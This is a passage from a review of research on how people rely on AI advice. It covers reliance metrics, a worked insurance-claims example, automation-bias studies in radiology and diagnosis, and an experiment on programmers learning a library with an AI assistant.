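At the claims desk, it probably does little harm if the trainee never learns to convert foreign currencies because the software always does it. Relying on the software to decide whether a leak was sudden is riskier, because the software is sometimes wrong and she can only notice its mistakes if she can judge leaks herself. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that it is unsafe to lose critical reasoning and writing skills by relying on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because those skills support many other abilities and the models are not reliable enough across them.

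### Agreement, switching and two rates

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's. It cannot distinguish a person who followed the AI from one who reached the same answer independently. Counting only agreement with wrong advice comes closer to measuring over-reliance, but the person would have made some of those errors anyway.

To separate the two, experimenters ask for an answer before they show the advice, then let the person revise it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of times a person switched to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a fraction of the initial gap. If the trainee values a floor at £1,000, the software suggests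 £2,000 and she settles on £1,800, the weight is 0.8. Neither the switch fraction nor the weight of advice measures whether the change improved the answer.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's own errors that she corrects when the AI gives her the right answer:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers on which the AI was right

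Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of her own right answers that she keeps when the AI contradicts them:

RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers on which the AI was wrong

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical limit. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took this approach and ten used the older method, which scores how often people accept right and wrong advice without considering their first answer.

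The two rates are worth keeping apart because they can move in opposite directions, and a combined score can hide differences between them. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their own errors but also gave up more of their own right answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the experimenters presented the advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations than without them (37.7% against 40.0%, a gap that could be due to chance).

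The two rates leave out every case in which the person's initial answer matched the AI's, including cases where both were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The cases may still matter for a trainee, since software that confirms her mistake could make her more confident of it next time.

Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice also changes the task. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people at work often see the advice at once, and that a person who has committed to an answer may stick to it. But without first answers, an employer knows only how often staff accept the advice, which is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. In their example, an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person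 accepts seven of its ten recommendations. She gets all ten cases right if she rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four if she rejects three correct ones.

Questionnaires take less work than observing behaviour, but they measure only how much people say they rely on AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance with how often they followed the AI's advice and found a moderate correlation of 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

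### One hundred claims

The two rates make it possible to work out what happens to the trainee's decisions. Suppose that she handles 100 claims, that each has one right answer, "pay" or "refuse", and that she forms her own view before looking at the software's suggestion. The figures are invented, and the calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Alone, she is right on 70% of claims, whether or not the software is right.
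- When she is wrong and the software is right, she accepts its answer 90% of the time (RAIR = 90%).
- When she is right and the software is wrong, she keeps her answer 20% of the time (RSR = 20%).
- When they agree, she does not change her mind.

If the software is 85% accurate, it is right on 85 claims. She would have been right on 70% of those, or 59.5, and she stays right. She was wrong on the other 25.5 and corrects 90% of them, which adds 22.95. The software is wrong on 15 claims. She was right on 10.5 of these but keeps only 20% of her right answers, or 2.1. On the remaining 4.5, both are wrong. Her total is 59.5 + 22.95 + 2.1 = 84.55. (The fractions are averages over many sets of 100 claims.)

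The same steps with software that is 60% accurate give 42 + 16.2 + 5.6 = 63.8.

| Software's suggestion | Her first answer | Claims at 85% accuracy | Right in the end | Claims at 60% accuracy | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 59.5 | 59.5 | 42 | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 25.5 | 22.95 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 10.5 | 2.1 | 28 | 5.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
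| **Total** | | **100** | **84.55** | **100** | **63.8** |

With the better software, the trainee's manager sees her right decisions rise from 70 to nearly 85. But the software also disagreed with 10.5 of her original right answers, and she dropped 8.4 of them. Her manager doesn't see this loss in the total because she corrected more errors than she introduced. If the software's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy, and she keeps the same habits, she makes 63.8 right decisions, fewer than the 70 she would have made alone.

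If *a* is the software's accuracy as a fraction, her final accuracy is 0.14 + 0.83*a*. The software improves her accuracy only while it is more than about 67.5% accurate. The most questionable assumption is that her two rates stay the same as the software gets worse. She might notice the errors and become more sceptical, although on live claims she may not learn of them for months. The assumption that her errors are unrelated to the software's is also generous, since both probably make mistakes on the same odd claims.

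Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate, in terms of performance, when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The trainee fails this test with software that is 85% accurate, which would get 85 right on its own, and with software that is 60% accurate. With software that is 75% accurate, she would get 76.25 right and pass, even though she would still give up four out of five of her right answers when it contradicted them. The test measures how well she and the software work together, so an employer should not treat a pass as evidence that she can resist bad advice.

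### Following too often or following the wrong cases

At 85% accuracy, the trainee may not be over-relying at all. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. She over-relies if her level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and wants the best expected result, and under-relies if it is lower.

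The trainee and the software disagree on 36 of the 100 claims, and she follows it on 31.35 of them, or 87%. The software is right in 71% of these disagreements. If the files give her no way to tell which ones, it is rational to follow it every time, so by this definition she relies on it too little. If the files contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, she should follow it in 71% of them, so she relies on it too much. The software that is 60% accurate is right in only 39% of disagreements, so she should follow it rarely or never, but she follows it 84% of the time.

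This definition resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. When a person does better with an AI than alone but worse than the AI itself, she seems to have followed its advice too little. Yet researchers who examined such results often found that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which they called over-reliance. The trainee's 84.55 fits this pattern.

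Guo and colleagues also divide the loss in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. If the files settle every disagreement, the trainee could get 95.5 claims right, all except the 4.5 on which both she and the software were wrong. If she followed as many suggestions as she does now but chose them perfectly, she would get 89.65 right. Of the 10.95 right decisions she loses, 5.85 are reliance loss from following too often, and 5.1 are discrimination loss from following the wrong suggestions.

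The researchers applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and the reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main estimate makes a generous assumption about what a rational person could have known, but a stricter version led to the same conclusions. If this pattern is common, telling people to trust AI less will not help much, and they need ways to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

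### When the advice is a conversation

All of these measures suit software that suggests "pay" or "refuse". They work badly for a chatbot that drafts a letter to a customer over six exchanges and writes two good paragraphs and a third that misstates the policy. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in such work people don't accept or reject the AI's answer at a single point, that they may use only part of it, and that there may be no agreed right answer. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text stays in the final version, recording whether people check its sources, and planting errors to see who catches them.

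A choice between accepting and rejecting doubtful advice leaves out a third option, which is to look further. Warren and colleagues let their 208 participants either use the AI's prediction or do more research. This is closer to work at a claims desk, where the sensible response to a strange suggestion is often to check it, for example by calling the plumber.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a task a person hands over to AI. They count the steps the person takes with AI (*n*) and use a language model to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without it (*m*). The score is (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*. Among 40 experienced freelance programmers building web applications, those given one hour had an average score of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those given four hours, which fits earlier evidence that time pressure increases reliance.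 The two groups' ratings of mental effort did not clearly differ.

The researchers also asked the programmers ten questions about how their own code worked, because the score alone does not show whether the reliance was excessive. Among all participants, higher scores were only very weakly associated with poorer understanding (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation was stronger (−0.44) after the researchers excluded about 30% of participants, who had handed over a good deal of work and still understood their code. The second figure should be treated with caution, because the researchers chose whom to exclude after seeing the results, and excluding these participants was bound to strengthen the correlation.

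The people who were set aside are the most interesting for workplace learning. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over a plan. Heavy use may be appropriate for someone who uses a tool to learn, and limiting it could stop the activity that teaches them most.

### Under-reliance and algorithm aversion

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice one had good reason to accept. One cause is algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) for people's tendency to ignore an algorithm's accurate recommendations or avoid using it. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people can under-rely on AI when they overestimate their own ability or distrust machines because of past errors. A trainee who sees the software reject an obviously genuine claim in her first week might dismiss its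 next ten warnings, including the one about the reused invoice.

Schemmer and colleagues found what they regarded as substantial under-reliance in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants corrected only 30% of their own errors when the AI was right, but kept 72% of their right answers when it was wrong. However, the researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong, while participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was, but their scepticism suited the advice they received. The result looks much less like a failure if reliance is judged by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, rather than by the outcome of each decision.

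The claims example shows why an employer should not simply try to reduce reliance. Suppose a stern warning makes the trainee half as likely to switch to the software's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Her RAIR falls from 90% to 45%, and her RSR rises from 20% to 60%. With the 85% software, she now gets 77.3 claims right instead of 84.55. With the 60% software, she gets 66.9 right instead of 63.8, but she would still do better by ignoring it. If she instead learned to keep 60% of her right answers when the software is wrong, while still accepting 90% of its useful corrections, she would get 88.75 right with the better software and 75 with the worse. Both results are higher than she or the software would achieve alone.

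Real interventions can involve the same trade-off. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That trade-off may be worthwhile during training. A trainee who works through practice claims without looking at the suggestions is not under-relying if the purpose is to find out what she can do. Her first answers would also let her employer track whether the 70% is rising, provided she takes them seriously when she knows the software's answer comes next.

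## When trainees and workers follow wrong advice

In the worked example, the claims trainee kept only one in five of her right answers when the software contradicted them. That rate is fictional, but inexperienced radiologists did about as badly in an experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and use the standard scale to grade how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

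Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves rather than using a working product, and readers' mistakes did not affect patients. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists reading without AI. Some of the errors might therefore have happened anyway if the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, but this seems unlikely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include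 a baseline. Accuracy fell well below that baseline when the AI advice was wrong.

### Mistakes the doctors might have made anyway

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how many errors come from the advice itself. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all of them difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see.

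When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%), because doctors and the software tended to make the same mistakes. The 57% figure alone is therefore not evidence of heavy over-reliance, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

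When the suggestion was right, doctors' decisions matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) if they could not. Showing a suggestion raised agreement by roughly 17 points whether it was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but it seems that these doctors could hardly tell good advice from bad.

The doctors still did better with the assistant, because it was right more often than wrong. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Also, the doctors working without it could not look anything up, although they could in a real surgery.

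### What experience protects against

The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a sharper divide among 20 radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. Each resident read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening a year later. Across the study, half of the estimates were deliberately wrong, differing from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

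Residents in their first three years made the right choice in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Accuracy hardly changed among residents in their fourth and fifth years, going from 90.7% to 89.3%.

All the senior residents had completed a placement in breast imaging, so their experience of this particular work probably protected them. The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Among the seniors, the median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while among the juniors it was 4 and 3. The juniors seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong estimates without knowing enough to overrule them. A claims trainee who finds the word "pay" slightly odd next to a photograph of staining is in much the same position.

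The study was small, with ten residents in each group. A language model wrote the cases, two radiologists decided the right answers, and nobody had to read an actual image. The errors were also large, which made them easier for the seniors to notice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern across experience levels with real brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

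However, expertise is a poor predictor of whether any one person will follow wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. About 42% of the non-radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in both of those cases, but so did 28% of the radiologists, including some whose overall accuracy was fairly high. Another 28% of the radiologists resisted both errors. None of the personal characteristics measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled.

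Less able people may also have the most to gain from good advice. In the Spanish consultations, the quarter of doctors who did worst on their own improved by about 35 percentage points with the assistant, while the best quarter showed no clear gain. That result is exploratory, partly because a doctor who was unlucky in the unassisted cases would appear to improve. If it holds, an employer who takes the software away to protect trainees from wrong suggestions would also lose much of its benefit.

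### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

In all of these experiments, people could see the wrong advice on the screen and question it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) also studied errors of omission, where the software fails to flag a problem. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product. The product's errors were real, but the researchers had chosen the cases so that it missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms.

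Readers found a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they used it. With AI, their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47), which is consistent with a less thorough search.

False alarms did no such harm. With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had flagged, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram from the study that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, which displayed suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Scores that low may have reassured readers, even though the researchers counted the prompt as a false alarm.

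The study used a single product. Its readers had little experience of reading with AI, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. They always read the cases unaided first and with AI six weeks later, although remembering a case should have helped them find the cancer the second time.

Very experienced readers ignored false marks on brain scans, while readers with a median of 14 years in the job overlooked cancers when no mark appeared. The comparison is rough because the tasks and products differed. A plausible explanation is that a false mark directs an expert to a particular spot, which she can then use her knowledge to assess. Similarly, an experienced claims handler might reject an obviously wrong "investigate" recommendation in seconds, yet still pay the claim with the reused invoice if the AI doesn't flag it.

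Some visible errors are also harder to check than others. Gaube and colleagues found an especially large gap between good and bad advice on two X-rays. In both, the problem lay in a place that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Liu and colleagues likewise report that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, builds a broader hypothesis on this. AI has helped most reliably when it points to a spot on an image that the doctor can easily inspect. When it gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it from scratch. No trial has tested this hypothesis directly, but it would explain much of the evidence. The claims trainee can look up an invoice number that software flags as having appeared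 in March, but to check its assessment that the damage is consistent with a sudden leak, she needs to know what a sudden leak does to a floor.

The assistant's effect also varied with difficulty in the Spanish study. It raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research because they ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors had done. If those doctors were lucky on a case, it would count as easy, and the assisted doctors would look worse by comparison. Even so, a suggestion can only do harm when the person would otherwise have been right, and people are right most often in easy cases.

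### An early run of right answers

Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the supposed AI would seem credible, which is how an employer would introduce a good product. Every radiologist saw those ten cases first, so the experiment does not show whether they made any difference, though people may well become less careful after such a start.

The little direct evidence suggests that a short run of right or wrong advice matters less than one might think. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes an experiment that varied the order in which doctors saw right and wrong diagnostic suggestions. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later suggestions. The breast-screening readers had little experience with AI of any kind, and they still missed cancers when it did not flag them.

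Seeing errors may lower people's opinion of a system. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a follow-up that used the materials from Gaube and colleagues' experiment but gave only correct advice. Participants thought better of the AI's correct advice than those in the first experiment had, perhaps because the earlier group had also seen it make mistakes. The two groups were different people, so other explanations are possible. Participants in the follow-up were also more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a radiologist.

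None of this evidence covers a product that has worked well for two years. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser's editorial on the eye-tracking study. Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. This is her professional judgement, and an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot test it.

### Twenty hours of AI training

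If people follow wrong advice because they do not know how AI fails, teaching them about AI should help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

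Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the doctors lost about 28 points on average in the three flawed cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

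The course did not fully protect these doctors from flawed advice. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether it helped them, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the same flawed advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

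Employers should therefore not treat a general AI course for trainees as a safeguard. Knowing that language models sometimes invent things does not help a doctor identify which of six diagnoses is invented. The senior radiology residents who resisted wrong estimates had specific experience of breast imaging.

### Human advisers and self-confidence

Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by human experts, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI and the rest as coming from an experienced radiologist. The doctors diagnosed far more accurately with right advice than with wrong advice, and the label made no significant difference. Wrong advice misled them about as much when they thought a colleague had given it, although people sometimes discuss automation bias as if machines had a special influence.

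The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but they still followed it. This shows that people can rely on advice even when they trust it less, so scepticism about AI does not necessarily make workers careful when using it.

These doctors saw the advice together with the X-ray. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague only after looking at a case themselves. Advice that people see before they form their own view can become an anchor, so that they look for signs that confirm it. If this happens, part of what experimenters call automation bias comes from the timing of the advice, which an employer can change more easily than people's attitudes to machines.

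Doctors in the X-ray study felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, as did many who had followed bad advice. They had some doubt but followed the advice anyway. None of these experiments manipulated confidence, so they can't show whether making trainees more confident in themselves would help. Confidence without knowledge could also lead people to reject correct advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish senior residents who thought again from those who ignored the AI.

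### Time pressure

The programmers with a one-hour limit handed over more of their work to AI than those with four hours, but the evidence that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice is much weaker. The diagnosis trials gave everyone the same time limit, so they cannot show how a shorter one would have affected the results.

Cusacovich and colleagues come closest. They counted how many consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours and tested whether this changed the assistant's effect. The assistant seemed to help less when the recent workload was higher, but the result could easily be chance (*P* = 0.08). The result also does not show whether busy doctors accepted more bad suggestions or ignored more good ones.

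The studies do show that dealing with advice takes time. Consultations lasted about 11% longer with the assistant, an average of 364 seconds instead of 329. Readers in the eye-tracking study spent 34 seconds on a mammogram with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on one with none. If an insurer buys software to speed up its claims desk and sets targets to match, handlers may lose the time they would have spent checking the software's suggestions.

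### Good advice that doctors did not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from a trial at the end of 2023. Fifty American doctors, 24 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

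The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The doctors would have done much better by copying its answers, which on the face of it is a case of under-reliance.

The doctors may never have seen those answers, though. The researchers had refined a prompt over several attempts and entered it with the full case, whereas the doctors typed whatever they thought of asking. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped. Sánchez lists two other explanations, that doctors stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, and notes that the trial tested none of the three. Only the last two explanations involve doctors failing to accept good advice,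 since under the first they never received it.

Later results are more favourable. Cusacovich and colleagues cite *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 doctors, as finding a modest improvement on questions about treatment and care. The gain was much larger in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial that ended in May 2025. It enrolled 60 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use language models, and 58 completed it. Those with access to a model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the assisted doctors.

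Every participant had received the training, so it is unclear whether training explains the contrast with the American trial. The doctors without AI also scored much lower than the Americans, which left more room to improve.

Together with the trial of flawed recommendations, these results make it hard to describe doctors as simply too trusting or too sceptical. Similar people, given similar cases, accepted errors in one trial and left good answers unused in another. Trouble telling good advice from bad, like that found in the reanalysis of the law-school questions, would produce both results.

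### Work outside medicine

Doctors train for years before they use these systems, and they know that an error can kill someone. A claims handler in her third month lacks that training and doesn't have the same reason to be careful, so she might do worse. But her files usually contain documents she can read, and a wrong answer about an invoice is easier to check than a wrong answer about a shadow on a lung.

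A survey of the wider population by Gerlich, summarised in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), found that heavier users of AI handed over more of their thinking to it and scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich measured everything at one time, so the survey cannot show whether using AI lowered the scores or people who dislike hard thinking were drawn to AI. It also did not test whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

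The best reason to expect the medical results to apply elsewhere is that wrong advice misled doctors just as much when it was presented as coming from a human colleague. People outside hospitals also follow confident advisers when they are unsure. The size of the effect in an insurance office is unknown.

### Systems that are rarely wrong

Wrong advice was common in nearly all of these experiments. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in the chest X-ray study, 30% of the main set in the 2023 mammography experiment, and half of the cases for the doctors who received flawed recommendations. Researchers need many errors because they would otherwise have to pay radiologists to read thousands of images. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammography experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

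When fewer AI suggestions are wrong, the gap in accuracy between novices and experts shrinks, even if the novices get no better at spotting errors. If inexperienced radiologists were always 79.7% accurate with good suggestions and 19.8% accurate with bad ones, their overall accuracy would be 61.7% when 30% of suggestions were wrong and 78.5% when only 2% were. The same calculation for very experienced radiologists gives 71.3% and 81.6%, so the gap falls from nearly 10 percentage points to about 3. A manager who looked only at results would then find it much harder to see who could work safely without the software.

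The two rates might not stay the same. People who see an error every few cases have reason to become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily they would accept a rare mistake from a system that is usually right. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests the same. On the other hand, participants in a simulation may take less care than they would with a real patient.

The eye-tracking study also had an unusually high share of cancers. Forty of its 60 mammograms showed cancer, whereas ordinary screening in a large Swedish trial found five or six cancers for every thousand women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a set of cases with more cancers than usual may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist flags an abnormality.

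Studies without planted errors have more reassuring results. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested an approved AI product on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that radiologists were more accurate overall when they used it. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the 12 radiologists found 87.2% of cancers with the product and 81.7% without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. With the product, they spent more time looking at the lesions and less looking at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right place, but it may cause them to miss a cancer elsewhere.

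The Swedish MASAI trial is the best evidence from real work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per thousand women and the others found 5.0. If readers had been less careful when the AI flagged nothing, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per thousand with AI and 1.76 without, so there was no sign of this. However, the trial measured the whole programme, and some readers may still have missed cancers they would have caught alone.

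Most of the diagnosis trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind the models available at the end of 2026. Current models should make fewer mistakes, and the gap between what a model can do and what its user gets out of it may have widened. But the remaining errors are probably harder to spot because they are less likely to be absurd, and a newer model does not remove people's tendency to follow bad advice.

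An organisation also cannot assume that a product is accurate because many others have bought it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses could not see this pattern because they dealt with the alerts one patient at a time.

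## What AI help does to learning and keeping a skill

Experiments on wrong advice measure what people decide while they are using the AI. To find out what people have learned, researchers must test them without it.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers learning a tool they might need at work. They used the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All the programmers had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz,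 without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though Anthropic calls it 17% lower. The paper reports a smaller difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = 0.01).

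The programmers with AI scored lower and were not clearly faster. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (*P* = 0.39), and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the questions about finding bugs. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, so fixing them required learning something that was later on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned most from fixing errors, although they did not test this separately.

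Anthropic describes the programmers, who were new to Trio, as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show what happens to novice programmers.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them into six patterns of use.

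| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
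| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. Asking for explanations may not be what raised the scores, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the abler or more curious ones may have chosen to ask questions. If so, similar people in the group without AI might have scored 80%, and even the best users of the assistant would have scored lower than they would have without it. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is an average of two people. Anthropic says that this part of the analysis does not establish cause and effect.

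Nine people pasted the assistant's code and another nine typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores, which is evidence against a simple link between effort and learning.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. The programmers received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could, and had no particular reason to remember Trio afterwards. Someone who needed the library for a job might have asked more questions. But the coding agents of late 2026 can write and test whole programs, so a learner can finish a task having seen far less of the code than these programmers did. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to harm learning more than a chat assistant does.

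In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and recording screens. An employer who tells trainees to practise without AI can probably expect some of them to use it anyway.

### Students who learned more with AI

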